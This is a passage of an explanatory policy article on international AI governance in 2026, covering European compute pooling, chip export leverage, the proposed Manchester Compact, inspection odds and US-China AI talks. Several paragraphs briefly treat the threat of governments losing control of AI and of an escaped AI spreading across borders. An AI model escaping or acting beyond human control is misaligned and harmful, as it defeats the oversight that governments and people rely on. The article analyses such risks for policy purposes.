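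That would buy a useful amount of computing, but far too little to lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 to $60 billion. At that price, all seven European sites together would total well under one gigawatt. They could run downloaded models for hospitals, ministries and universities, and train specialised ones. But most of the chips would probably be American, so Washington could still limit Europe's supply.

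Pooling resources also takes time. France and Germany founded Airbus in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. A coalition that needed 30 years to catch up would be too late if AGI arrived within five years.

Smaller countries may have more leverage through what others need from them. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could agree not to supply chips or chipmaking equipment to any government that refused inspections or used AGI to threaten its neighbours. The threat would be more believable against China, to which most of them already restrict exports, than against the United States, which protects them. Countries without chip industries could offer land and electricity for data centres, or act as neutral hosts for chips that a leading country gave up as security for its promise.

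### Agreed limits and the Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree on common rules for AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that countries must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government is putting this agreement ahead of a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament.

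Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs both the United States and China, so Britain cannot make it work alone. The compact would help more with loss of control than with domination, because a government could keep full control of an AGI and still use it to threaten others.

Stricter limits would require inspectors to verify that the systems they knew about followed the rules and that no others existed. Patell and Guest consider both difficult, and the second might mean tracking most of a country's advanced chips. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance each month of finding a hidden project, they would have about a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year but only 27 percent within three months. A fast intelligence explosion might be over before they found the project.

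Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt could work, because the dangerous skills that would trigger it, such as hacking, are the ones armies want. Each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful about shared safety research, which could succeed even if negotiations over limits failed. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so a country that finds a better method of control has a reason to share it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing methods of controlling AI requires little trust from either Beijing or Washington. But a method that makes AI more obedient also makes it a more reliable tool for a government that wants to dominate others.

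### The talks between Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The visit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS that the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

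They also agreed to hold regular talks on AI but described them differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the talks an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. The White House named them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

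On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to work together on its security risks. This is a bad sign for the Manchester Compact, which depends on Trump, but he prefers to deal with China directly.

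The next day, Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. A human could be "involved" by studying each target, or by approving a list of a thousand targets in a minute. Still, the promise goes further than the one Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

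The incident channel is probably the most useful result, since a government that lost control of an AI could warn the other government not to mistake the AI's actions for an attack. The channel only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Other countries are not part of the channel, although an escaped AI could reach them just as quickly.

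### How the remedies conflict

The new American chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Washington sees the rule as preserving a lead that makes it safe to negotiate, but Beijing may see it as preparation for American dominance. Tighter controls could also leave China with less to lose in a war over Taiwan, because the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories would hurt China less if it already couldn't buy their best chips.

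Many people in Washington would accept a slowdown in AI development only if the United States stayed ahead the whole time, and Amodei sets the same condition. With a seven-month lead, American companies could spend five months on safety work and still be two months ahead. If China caught up, they would no longer have that time. So the people who most want to slow down often support chip controls as well.

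RAND's payoffs suggest how the two aims might be compatible. Suppose that being first to build AGI is worth 100 to either country, being second is worth 20, and the harm from accelerating is 10. If both countries hold back, the United States has a 90 percent chance of being first. Accelerating alone would raise that to 95 percent, a gain worth 4, so the United States would hold back. China could raise its own chance from 10 to 30 percent by accelerating alone, a gain worth 16, so it would accelerate. But if being second were worth 60 to China, because it trusted the United States to share the benefits and leave it alone, its gain from accelerating would fall to 8, and it would hold back too.

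In this example, a large lead makes restraint easy for the leader but does not persuade the follower. The same would be true if China led the United States. Chip controls would therefore have to come with believable reassurance, but each new restriction makes a promise of good treatment less convincing. Similarly, a government that hides its data centres from spies and saboteurs also prevents inspectors from confirming that it is keeping an agreement.
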